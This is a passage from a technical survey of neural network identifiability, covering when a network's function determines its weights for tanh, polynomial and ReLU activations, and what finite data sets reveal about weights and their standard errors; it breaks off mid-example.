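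Sequences can overlap, however. A unit with poles at the odd integers and another with poles at the even integers would together look like a single unit with poles at all the integers. Fefferman's generic conditions keep such overlaps under control:

- Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer with a nonzero weight.
- Every bias is nonzero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.
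- The ratio of the weights from one unit to two units in the next layer is never a fraction with a denominator of 100D² or less, where D is the width of that next layer.

For a layer of ten units, the last condition excludes weight ratios equal to any fraction with a denominator up to 10,000. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would violate it, since their ratio is 3/7. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy all the conditions with probability one, but pruned networks, convolutional networks and networks without biases do not satisfy them. The theorem also applies only when both networks being compared meet the conditions, so it does not rule out a non-generic network computing the same function as a generic one.

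### Symmetries of the activation function

In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) removed these restrictions for tanh. They start from affine symmetries, which are linear combinations of shifted and scaled copies of an activation function that equal a constant. Apart from the trivial case in which a copy cancels itself, tanh has only tanh(z) + tanh(−z) = 0, which gives the sign flip.

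Other functions have richer relations. The clipped ReLU, c(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), satisfies

c(z) = ½c(2z) + ½c(2z − 1).

We can therefore replace one unit with two, replace either of those with two more, and continue indefinitely. So infinitely many networks of different sizes compute the same function as a single clipped ReLU unit.

Vlačić and Bölcskei ask when such substitutions connect all the networks with a given function. They first simplify each network until no substitution can remove another unit and every remaining unit has a path to the output. In their "null-net" theorem, they prove that substitutions connect all simplified networks with the same function if and only if no simplified network with any units computes zero everywhere. Similarly, a linear map is one-to-one exactly when it sends only the zero vector to zero. Running two networks with the same function side by side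 and subtracting their outputs gives a network that computes zero. If every such network can be simplified, some units in the two original networks must be related by a symmetry.

For tanh, they use an argument about poles to show that no simplified network computes zero, so Sussmann's conditions extend to any depth. A tanh network's weights are identifiable if every hidden unit has a nonzero input weight and a path to the output through nonzero weights, and no two units in a layer have the same input weights and bias up to sign. These conditions are also necessary in a fully connected network. They allow zero biases, missing connections and rational weight ratios, and a version of the theorem covers skip connections, which bypass one or more layers. The theorem also applies to the logistic function and to a wider class of functions built from shifted copies of tanh.

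ReLU networks fail the null-net condition, as do networks with leaky ReLU, clipped ReLU or absolute-value units. For example,

max(0, max(0, t) + 1) − max(0, max(0, t)) = 1

for every t, because the inner ReLU never returns a negative number. The relation depends on two layers acting together, so no symmetry of a single layer can remove it.

### Polynomial activations

If each hidden unit computes a power zʳ of its input, the network computes a polynomial, and Sussmann's conditions are no longer sufficient. With squares,

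x² + y² = (0.6x + 0.8y)² + (0.8x − 0.6y)².

Each side is a network with two units, and no unit is dead, constant or duplicated. However, no reordering or rescaling turns one side into the other. Polynomials of a fixed degree have only finitely many coefficients, so any large enough set of units is linearly dependent. Identifiability therefore depends on the layer widths as well as the degree r.

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies these networks using tensors, which are arrays with any number of indices. In a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, the coefficients of the polynomial form an array with r indices. Each hidden unit contributes a term built by multiplying entries of its input weight vector, so recovering the weights means splitting the array into a sum of such terms. When r = 2, the array is a matrix,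 and rotations like the one above give other ways to split it. With three or more indices, a theorem of Joseph Kruskal guarantees a unique split if the weight vectors are sufficiently independent. Two cubed units with two inputs and one output are therefore identifiable for almost all weights. Two squared units with two inputs are also identifiable for almost all weights if the network has two outputs, because the second output adds an index to the array.

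Usevich and colleagues prove that a deep network's identifiability can be established by examining two consecutive weight layers at a time. If each pair is identifiable when its number of inputs is cut to the narrowest width up to that point, then for almost every setting of the whole network's weights, only finitely many other settings give the same function, apart from reorderings and rescalings. This gives simple sufficient conditions for networks without biases.

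| Layer widths | Degrees that suffice |
|---|---|
| Never increasing, at least two outputs | 2 or more in every hidden layer |
| Never increasing, one output | 2 or more, but at least 3 in the last hidden layer |
| Narrowing to b units, then widening | 2 or more up to the narrowest layer, then at least d/(b − 1) for a later hidden layer of d units |
| Any widths of at least 2 before the output | At least 2d − 1 for a hidden layer of d units |

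The last row improves on earlier work. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) studied the dimension of the set of functions that such a network can compute. This dimension reaches its maximum exactly when almost every setting has finitely many alternatives. In *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*, Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) proved the 2019 paper's conjecture that a high enough degree always achieves this maximum, except in networks with a layer of width one. Their bound on the degree grows with the square of the largest width, while the bound in the last row grows only linearly. Under the newer bound, degree 19 is enough for a layer of ten units, or 21 if the network has biases.

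Unlike the pole arguments, the proof for deep networks examines the Jacobian at a single setting of the weights. The rank of the Jacobian depends on determinants that are polynomials in the weights. A polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere, so finding one setting where the Jacobian has maximal rank proves that it has maximal rank at almost all settings. The argument does not identify the exceptions, and it proves only that the alternatives are finite in number. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that almost every setting has none.

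They do show that, for particular weight settings, other weights can compute the same function even when each pair of layers, taken alone, has unique weights. In their example, the two outputs are (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². One network squares x² + y² and x² − y². Another squares x² + y² and 2xy, then computes the second output as (x² + y²)² − (2xy)², which equals (x² − y²)².

Other results go beyond pure powers and fully connected layers. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, prove that with a sufficiently generic polynomial activation, almost every function a deep fully connected network can compute comes from only finitely many weight settings, and almost every function a convolutional network can compute comes from exactly one. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) extends generic identifiability to networks whose layers add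 their input to their output.

### Necessary conditions and activations not covered

The weights of a fully connected tanh or logistic network of any depth are identifiable from its function if and only if the network has no dead, constant or duplicated units. Fefferman's conditions on biases and weight ratios are sufficient, but the later theorem shows that they are not necessary.

The degree bounds for polynomial networks are also sufficient but not necessary. If the narrowest layer has five units and the activation is a square, the table allows later hidden layers of up to eight units, but Usevich and colleagues note that stronger tensor theorems allow ten. With squared units and no biases, however, a layer of three units cannot feed an identifiable layer of more than six, because a quadratic form in three variables has only six coefficients. Adding a spare unit to any hidden layer always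 creates infinitely many equivalent weight settings, as it does in tanh networks.

The theorems for deep networks leave out the activations that most current models use. Besides ReLU, these include GELU (z times the normal distribution function) and SiLU (z times the logistic function), which serves as the gate in SwiGLU layers. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a further gap. All three smooth functions share a relation with ReLU:

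φ(z) − φ(−z) = z.

GELU, SiLU and softplus have no rescaling symmetry, but two units whose input and output weights have opposite signs can compute a straight line with any input weight. For each of these activations φ, both φ(x) − φ(−x) and ½φ(2x) − ½φ(−2x) equal x. Vlačić and Bölcskei's theory does not cover relations like this, in which the units add up to a linear function instead of a constant. GELU also has no complex poles, so a proof for it would need another way to tell the units apart. Polynomials can closely approximate all these functions over a bounded range of inputs, but this does not extend the polynomial theorems to them, because two different weight settings can give functions that differ slightly under the approximation but are equal in the limit.

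## When does the function of a deep ReLU network determine its weights?

The proofs for tanh networks rely on complex poles, which ReLU does not have. A ReLU network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function, and the information about its weights is in the boundaries between the linear pieces.

A single hidden unit v·max(0, w·x + u) has its crease where w·x + u = 0, which is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane for more. The position of the crease gives w and u up to a common factor. Rescaling leaves the size of that factor free. Once we choose it, the change in the gradient at the crease gives v, because the gradient changes by v·w when we cross from the side where w·x + u is negative.

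The crease alone does not determine on which side the unit is active, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by the linear function z and so have the same crease and the same jump in gradient across it.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Flipping unit j so that it is active on the other side of its crease changes the function by −v_j(w_j·x + u_j). If we also adjust the output bias to absorb the constants, flipping several units together leaves the function unchanged exactly when the products v_j w_j of those units sum to zero.

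Theiss and colleagues give an example with the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two different networks compute it:

max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

max(0, 1 − x) − 2·max(0, −x) + max(0, −x − 1)

In the first network the products v_j w_j are 1, −2 and 1, which sum to zero, so flipping all three units gives the second network. The tent has three creases and each unit can make only one, so both networks are minimal. Neither is identifiable, because no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

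The same reasoning applies to any network of M units with nonzero weights and M distinct creases. Any other network with M units and the same function must have one unit on each crease, so it can differ only by trivial symmetries and flips. The weights are therefore identifiable if and only if no nonempty set of units has products v_j w_j that sum to zero. For ten units, there are 1,023 sets to check. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one.

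Pierre Stock and Rémi Gribonval proved necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability in networks with one hidden layer in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (2023). Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) also covers the degenerate cases, in which several units combine into a single linear function.

### Reading the layers from bent creases

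The crease of a second-layer unit usually has bends. It changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer crease, because the unit's input depends on which first-layer units are active. The first-layer crease continues straight through the crossing, so the crease that bends is the one from the later layer.

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂)

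f(x) = max(0, 4 − h₁ − 2h₂) + 3·max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1).

Suppose we can evaluate f anywhere but do not know its weights. We would find four creases. Two are the axes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the other two bend. The inner one runs up the line x₁ = 1 to (1, 0), turns towards (0, 1), and then runs left along x₂ = 1. The outer one follows the same pattern, turning at (4, 0) and (0, 2). The gradients of f between the creases are as follows.

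| Inputs | Inside both bent creases | Between them | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | (−1, −2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | (0, −2) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | (0, 0) | none | none |

We can now recover the weights in order:

1. The axes stay straight where the other creases cross them, so they belong to the first layer and the bent creases belong to the second.
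2. The function is constant when both inputs are negative, so both first-layer units are inactive there. If we set the length of their input weights to 1, they must be max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂).
3. The outer crease passes through (h₁, h₂) = (4, 0) and (0, 2), so the input to its unit is a multiple of h₁ + 2h₂ − 4. The inner crease passes through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a multiple of h₁ + h₂ − 1.
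4. When both inputs are positive, crossing the inner crease outwards changes the gradient by (3, 3), and crossing the outer one changes it by (1, 2). With the multiples set to 1 or −1, the output weights are 3 and 1.
5. Inside both creases the gradient is (−1, −2). Only 4 − h₁ − 2h₂ has this gradient, so the outer unit is active there and the inner unit is not.
6. The function equals 4 when both inputs are negative. The outer unit supplies all of this, so the output bias is 0.

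In *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (2020), David Rolnick and Konrad Kording developed this idea into an algorithm that approximately recovers a deep network's weights from its outputs at chosen inputs. The algorithm requires every unit's crease to cross the creases of all units in the adjacent layers, and these crossings to be visible in the network's output.

Their result has two limitations, which Grillo and Montúfar describe. It does not determine which way the units in the last hidden layer face, as in the tent function. It also establishes uniqueness only among networks that satisfy the same crossing conditions, so a network that violates them could still compute the same function. A stronger result would show that the weights are unique among all generic weights, a class that excludes a set of probability zero where creases meet in exceptional ways or products of weights cancel.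 A still stronger result would show that they are unique among all weights, as the definition of identifiability requires.

### Sufficient conditions for deep networks

In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from the input to the last hidden layer. They proved that if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, there is an open set of weight settings that are each unique among generic weights. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so these settings are not isolated special cases.

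Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gave another sufficient condition for networks of this shape that covers some examples outside Phuong and Lampert's result. Their proof recovers the weights one layer at a time and needs the function only on a subset of the input space, such as the region where inputs occur. They also state that if a network meeting the condition generated the outcomes without noise, any network of the same architecture with zero expected error must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

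Stock and Gribonval used an algebraic approach based on the product of the weights along each path from an input or a bias to an output. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on the path and divides the next by the same number, so the product doesn't change. In the worked example, the path from x₂ through h₂ and the inner unit has the product 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. This is the derivative of f with respect to x₂ in the outermost region, where the inner unit is the only active one in the second layer. As long as no unit switches on or off, the outputs are linear functions of the path products. Stock and Gribonval used this to reduce local identifiability to a linear algebra problem, and derived conditions for it that need only a finite set of inputs.

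Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, considered wide networks instead of narrowing ones. They call any freedom in the weights beyond reordering and rescaling a "hidden symmetry", and they set out to prove that weights without hidden symmetries exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Their construction makes the creases of adjacent layers cross. However, Grillo and Montúfar point out that it does not appear to ensure that these crossings can be detected from the network's function. If all units of a later layer are inactive near a crossing, the output is constant there and does not reveal the crossing.

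| Result | Architectures | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording | Any in which the creases cross as required | Uniqueness among networks with the same crossing property, apart from flips in the last hidden layer |
| Phuong and Lampert | Widths at least 2 and never increasing | An open set of weights that are unique among generic weights |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Widths never increasing | A sufficient condition on the weights, using the function on part of the input space |
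| Stock and Gribonval | Any depth | Conditions for local identifiability, and necessary and sufficient conditions for one hidden layer |
| Grigsby and colleagues | No layer narrower than the input | Existence of weights without hidden symmetries, with the gap described above |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden widths at least 2 | An open set of weights that are unique among all weights |

### Almost every architecture has some identifiable weights

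Grillo and Montúfar (May 2026) proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. Their theorem removes the earlier restrictions on how widths may change from layer to layer.

The proof builds a suitable network layer by layer. The first layer's creases run almost parallel and do not meet within a bounded region of inputs. The units are oriented so that at least one is active at every input in the region. Two units are the minimum for this, because a single unit is inactive on one side of its crease. The second layer's creases all lie close to one bent crease that crosses every crease of the first layer, and later layers repeat the pattern. Because every layer always has an active unit, no layer hides the creases of earlier ones.

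Next, Grillo and Montúfar draw an arrow from one crease to another if the second bends at the first. For generic weights, these arrows depend only on the function. In the constructed network, arrows run from every crease to every crease in the next layer, so the creases must belong to the same layers in any generic network with the same architecture and function. Rolnick and Kording's method then recovers everything except the flips in the last hidden layer. Those flips would require a cancellation that does not occur for generic weights.

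Non-generic weights might still compute the same function. These weights form a set of lower dimension, so the functions they realise also form a set of lower dimension than the set of all functions the architecture can realise. Excluding those functions still leaves an open set of weights, and each setting in it is unique among all weights.

The theorem also settles the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the highest rank that the Jacobian can reach over all weights and all finite sets of inputs. Each hidden unit has one rescaling that never affects the function, so the functional dimension cannot exceed the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar prove that it equals this number. For widths 2-2-2-1, the count is:

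- first hidden layer: 2 × 2 weights and 2 biases, or 6
- second hidden layer: 2 × 2 weights and 2 biases, or 6
- output: 2 weights and 1 bias, or 3
- functional dimension: 15 − 4 = 11.

The Fisher matrix of this network therefore has rank at most 11 at every setting of its 15 weights. If the inputs cover the whole input space, fixing the scale of each of the four hidden units leaves an invertible 11 × 11 matrix at typical points of the identifiable open set.

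Elsewhere the rank can be much lower. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) defines a dimension at each setting of the weights, and this dimension varies between settings. If all weights and biases into the second hidden layer are negative, that layer is always inactive. The output is then constant and only the output bias can change it, so the dimension is 1. In the 2-2-2-1 architecture, one in 64 sign patterns has this property. Zhao and colleagues note that the dimension can differ even between settings that give the same function. If the second-layer units are active on different regions but have output weights of zero, the output is again constant, but changing the two output weights and the output bias can now alter it in three independent directions.

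*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar) proves that most architectures have some identifiable weight settings. It does not establish how much of the weight space these settings occupy or whether training reaches them.

The requirement of width two has a reason. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a layer of width one have no identifiable weights at all, and two hidden layers of one unit each are enough to produce this. Write z for the input to the first unit. After rescaling, the second unit computes max(0, c + max(0, z)) or max(0, c − max(0, z)), unless a zero weight makes the output constant. There are four cases:

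- In max(0, c + max(0, z)) with c ≥ 0, the second ReLU has no effect. Raising c and lowering the output bias to match changes nothing.
- In max(0, c + max(0, z)) with c < 0, the output is the same as that of max(0, c + z), and the crease of the first unit is invisible. Its bias can shift if c shifts in the opposite direction.
- In max(0, c − max(0, z)) with c > 0, the output also equals c − max(0, c − max(0, c − z)), which has the opposite signs on its first-layer weights and output weight.
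- In max(0, c − max(0, z)) with c ≤ 0, the output is constant.

Every setting of the weights therefore has a genuinely different equivalent.

### How much of the weight space is identifiable?

Hidden creases also occur in wider networks. Take

f(x) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − 1).

On the line x₁ = 0, the input to the second-layer unit is −1 or less, so the unit is inactive along the whole first-layer crease. We can therefore move the crease. For instance,

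f(x) = max(0, max(0, x₁ + 3) − max(0, x₂) − 4)

for every x. The first bias can take any value from −1 upwards, as long as the second one compensates.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that this mechanism and two simpler ones account for every failure in one class of deep networks. The class consists of generic networks with two hidden layers in which the first hidden layer has at least two units and is no wider than the input. Their weights fail to be identifiable if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

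1. Some second-layer unit has only negative input weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
2. Some second-layer unit has only positive input weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
3. For one first-layer unit, every second-layer unit has a positive weight from it, negative weights from all the others and a negative bias, so the second layer hides its crease.

This condition is necessary and sufficient, and checking it requires only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. The proof depends on the first layer having no more units than inputs, which lets its outputs take every combination of non-negative values. The signs therefore determine when each second-layer unit is active.

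The worked example passes. Its second-layer units have sign patterns (−, −, +) and (+, +, −), with the bias last.

We can also use the condition to calculate how common identifiable weights are. Let n₁ and n₂ be the widths of the hidden layers. If all sign patterns are equally likely, the identifiable share is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁ + 1)).

| Widths | Share of weights that are identifiable |
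|---|---|
| 2-2-2-1 | 53.1% |
| 4-4-4-1 | 77.2% |
| 10-10-10-1 | 99.0% |
| 2-2-10-1 | 5.6% |

For 2-2-2-1, the share is 34 of 64 sign patterns. The share is low for 2-2-10-1 because each of the ten second-layer units has only two input weights and a bias. The chance that all three have the same sign is one in four, and a single such unit breaks identifiability.

Randomly drawn tanh weights are identifiable with probability one. But in 47 per cent of weight settings for a 2-2-2-1 ReLU network, the weights can be varied continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the network's function. The Fisher matrices at these settings therefore have additional null directions. The 47 per cent figure is for random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and training could raise or lower it.

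For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Grigsby and colleagues estimated functional dimension numerically at random initial weights. Their results indicate that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as depth increases, and rises towards 1 as width and input dimension increase.

### Minimal networks that are not identifiable

By Sussmann's theorem, a tanh network with one hidden layer is identifiable if and only if it is minimal. For ReLU networks, identifiable weights are still always minimal, because if a network is not minimal, we can realise its function with some unit switched off, and that unit's weights are then free to vary.

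The tent function is a counterexample to the converse, but it depends on an exact cancellation. The function max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − 1) is a more robust counterexample. Its network is minimal: the output varies with both x₁ and x₂, so one first-layer unit could not replace the two, and without the second-layer unit the output would be constant. Yet the network's first crease can move without changing the function. Any small change to the weights preserves both properties.

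Grillo and Montúfar prove that open sets of non-identifiable weights exist in architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer (including the output), and at least four units in the last hidden layer. These architectures also have open sets of identifiable weights, so both kinds occupy a positive volume of weight space.

In this construction, all layers before the last hidden one are identifiable. Two units of the last hidden layer are active at every input, so together they contribute only a linear map, VW, where W contains their input weights and biases and V their output weights. As in a layer with identity activation, we can replace W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ without changing the network's function, provided M is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix close enough to the identity to keep both units active. Two of M's four entries correspond to rescaling the units, so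 the weights can vary in at least two other directions without changing the function.

Both units are needed even though neither creates a crease, because their joint linear map has rank 2 and a single always-active unit can supply only rank 1. The remaining units produce the visible creases, and flipping them does not in general supply the rest of the linear map.

Removing every unit that the function does not need is necessary for a ReLU network to be identifiable, but not sufficient. For polynomial networks, by contrast, Grillo and Montúfar note that if one generic setting of the weights is identifiable, all generic settings are.

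### The missing condition for deeper and wider networks

No condition as simple as the sign check exists for deep ReLU networks in general. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that checking two consecutive layers at a time, which works for polynomial networks, fails for ReLU networks because a layer's behaviour depends on the range of values it receives. Suppose the second layer contains the unit g = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂), whose output never exceeds 1. A third-layer unit max(0, 5 − g), considered alone, has a crease at g = 5. In the full network g never reaches 5, so the unit is always active and changes to the next layer's biases can offset a change in its bias.

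When the first layer is wider than the input, its outputs no longer fill the whole range of non-negative combinations, and the number of pieces to examine can grow rapidly with width. Signs alone are then not enough to tell which creases are visible.

Results on computational complexity suggest that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. For generic networks in their class, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two weight settings compute the same function. If the first layer can be wider than the input, or the weights can be non-generic, the same problem is coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Hardness for wide networks with generic weights is likely but unproved. These results make a simple test for identifiability less likely but don't rule one out, because deciding whether two given networks are equivalent differs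 from deciding whether one network has any inequivalent alternative.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "not x" is 1 − x. Small ReLU networks can compute all three operations. Two non-degenerate networks give the same output for every input between 0 and 1 if and only if one formula can be turned into the other by applying the logic's axioms finitely many times. Real-valued weights require extra axioms.

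This covers equivalences between networks of different depths, such as

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

It therefore supplies the complete set of rules that Vlačić and Bölcskei's earlier theory lacked for ReLU. These rules connect equivalent networks through chains of steps, but the intermediate formulas need not correspond to networks. Someone with a particular set of weights would still have to find out whether any chain leads to different weights in the same architecture.

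Work since May 2026 has not closed the gap. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, from November, has a result on whole-space symmetries, but it does not determine which individual weight settings have additional freedom. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026), from the same month, lists the classes of networks whose equivalent weights have been completely described: those with tanh and related activations, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and the generic ReLU networks with two hidden layers that Gegenfurtner and colleagues analysed. For other deep ReLU networks, the known conditions on the weights are either sufficient or necessary, but not both.

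## What can a finite data set say about the weights?

The theorems on tanh and ReLU networks assume that the network's function is known at every input. A data set gives only the outputs at n inputs, usually with noise, and very different functions may fit them equally well.

The XOR task is a small example. A network must return 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on this task from random starting points. They found six distinct networks, which fell into two families that compute different functions. Networks of this size can compute both of the following:

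max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both are correct on all four inputs, but at (½, ½) the first returns 0 and the second returns 1.

### The rank of the Jacobian on a sample

The Jacobian J of a sample contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row for each observed output and one column for each weight. A small change Δ in the weights therefore changes the outputs by about JΔ. The rank of J cannot exceed its number of rows, so a network with 10,000 weights and 500 scalar outcomes has at least 9,500 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the outputs to first order. If each of the 500 inputs had ten outcomes, J would have 5,000 rows, and at least 5,000 such directions would remain.

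Along many of these directions, the weights can follow a path that leaves all 500 outputs exactly unchanged. If the activation is smooth and the 500 rows are linearly independent, then by the implicit function theorem, the weights that reproduce these outputs form a smooth surface of dimension 9,500 near the current setting.

Measuring the outcome again at the same input reduces the noise but repeats an existing row, so the rank stays the same. New inputs can raise the rank, but never above the functional dimension, which is 11 for the ReLU network with widths 2-2-2-1 and 15 weights.

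Having more observations than weights does not guarantee that the Jacobian has full rank. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, studied neural differential equations, in which a network computes a system's rate of change from its current state. One of their networks had four hidden layers of 20 tanh units and 1,362 weights. They trained it on 2,500 noise-free measurements of a simulated oscillator, yet its Jacobian had rank 1,259, which leaves 103 flat directions. The measurements all came from one trajectory, so they covered only a single curve in the network's two-dimensional input space.

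### Which quantities are estimable?

The singular value decomposition J = USVᵀ separates weight changes that affect the observed outputs from those that do not. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in weight space, and each vᵢ has a singular value sᵢ ≥ 0. A small step of length t along vᵢ changes the list of observed outputs by a vector of length about t·sᵢ. We call the direction vᵢ seen if sᵢ is positive and unseen if it is zero. If the noise has variance σ², the data determine the position along a seen direction vᵢ with a standard error of σ/sᵢ.

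A quantity q(θ) is estimable if its gradient lies in the row space of J, meaning that the gradient is a linear combination of the rows. Small steps in unseen directions then leave q unchanged to first order. If g is the gradient, the standard error of q is

σ·√(Σ (g·vᵢ)²/sᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the seen directions. The network's output at an observed input is always estimable, because its gradient is one of the rows of J. The output at a new input need not be.

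For a single weight, Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, give an equivalent test. A weight is unidentified exactly when its column in J is a linear combination of the other columns, because changes in the other weights can then compensate for a change in this one. They illustrate their method with the polynomial

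θ₁ + θ₂t² + θ₃[(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) + 2].

Suppose we observe it only at t = 1, 2 and 3. The bracket equals 2 each time, so the column for θ₃ is twice the column for θ₁. The data determine θ₂ and θ₁ + 2θ₃, but not θ₁ or θ₃ separately. The parameters (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0) both give 3 + t² at the observed points, but at t = 4 the first gives 25 and the second gives 19.

The gradient condition has to hold throughout a neighbourhood, not just at the fitted weights. In the model y = a·b·x + ε, the quantity (a − 2)² has zero gradient at (2, 1), so it satisfies the condition there, but it is not a function of the product ab, which is all that the data determine. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, prove that if the rank of the observations' derivative is constant near a point, a quantity is locally a smooth function of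 the observations if and only if, at every nearby point, all unseen directions leave it unchanged to first order. Their theorem also covers very wide networks described by the distribution of their hidden units' weights. If the quantity of interest is the whole list of weights, the condition reduces to J having full column rank.

### Standard errors for a single weight

To compare the usual formulas in the two-weight model, suppose the fitted weights are (a, b) = (2, 1), the noise variance is 1 and the mean of x² over n observations is 1. Each row of J is a multiple of (b, a) = (1, 2), so the only nonzero singular value is √(5n), in the direction (1, 2)/√5. The unseen direction is (2, −1)/√5.

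The gradient of the product ab is (1, 2), so the product is estimable. Its standard error is √5/√(5n) = 1/√n, or 0.032 for 1,000 observations. The gradient of a alone is (1, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, 2), so a is not estimable. The textbook formula for its standard error needs the inverse of JᵀJ, which does not exist.

One substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of JᵀJ and leaves the zeros as they are. This assumes that we know the position along every unseen direction exactly. The variance of a is then 1/(25n), and the standard error is 0.2/√n. With 1,000 observations, the 95 per cent interval for a runs from 1.988 to 2.012, although (4, ½) and (−2, −1) fit the data just as well. At (4, ½), the same formula gives a standard error of 0.031/√n for a.

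This number is meaningless as a measure of uncertainty about the true a, but it does describe how much a would vary if we repeated training with fresh data from a fixed starting point. Gradient flow from (√3, 0) keeps a² − b² equal to 3, so a small change in the fitted slope changes a by one fifth as much. The slope has standard error 1/√n, so a has standard error 0.2/√n around a value that depends on the starting point.

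Another substitute is a damped inverse, which adds a penalty λ to each diagonal entry of JᵀJ before inverting. With noise variance 1, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a normal prior with variance 1 on each weight. For n = 1,000 the eigenvalues become 5,001 and 1, so the variance of a is

(1/5)/5,001 + (4/5)/1 ≈ 0.00004 + 0.8 ≈ 0.80.

The second term comes from the penalty alone and does not shrink as n grows. The prior variance was 1, and even a million observations would reduce it only to 0.80. Raising the penalty to 10 would lower the variance to 0.08. The variance also depends on which of the equivalent settings we use. Training with the original penalty would end near (√2, √2), where the same calculation gives 0.50.

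The table compares the standard errors at (2, 1) for 1,000 observations.

| Calculation | Standard error of a | Standard error of ab |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Damped inverse, penalty 1 | 0.894 | 0.032 |
| Damped inverse, penalty 10 | 0.283 | 0.032 |
| Damped sandwich, penalty 1 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| b held fixed at 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior with a normal distribution around its peak, typically uses a damped inverse as its covariance. Its variance for a single weight can therefore come mostly from the prior. The delta method computes the variance of a quantity of interest by multiplying a covariance matrix on both sides by that quantity's gradient. If the quantity is not estimable, the result depends on the variance we assigned to directions in weight space that the data do not constrain.

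The sandwich estimator protects against a wrong noise model by placing a direct estimate of the score's variability between two copies of the inverse. It does not help with unseen directions, because the scores do not vary along them. With the same penalty of 1, the damped sandwich gives a standard error for a about 141 times smaller than the damped inverse does. All the methods agree on ab, because it is estimable and the penalty is small compared with the eigenvalue of 5,000 in the direction that changes ab.

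Another option is to treat some of the weights as known. In *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026) note that a singular Fisher matrix invalidates the usual standard errors for a network's deep layers. They train the whole network, then freeze every layer except the last. They refit the last layer and any ordinary regression coefficients by maximum likelihood, and compute standard errors for these parameters only.

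These standard errors are conditional on the features that the frozen layers compute. In the two-weight model, if b is held at 1, the standard error of a is 1/√n. If b is held at ½, the estimate of a is 4 and its standard error is 2/√n. Both imply the same standard error for the slope. In a larger network, however, fresh data would lead to different frozen features, and the conditional standard errors leave out this variation. The last layer's information matrix must also be nonsingular, but it is singular if two of the hidden units that feed the layer are duplicates.

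### Nearly equal functions with distant weights

The Jacobian describes small changes around one setting of the weights. We might also hope that if two networks compute nearly the same function, some pair of settings for them is close together. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, call this property inverse stability and show that it fails for ReLU networks. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden units and no biases:

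g(x) = k·max(0, k·x₁) − k·max(0, k·x₁ − x₂/k²).

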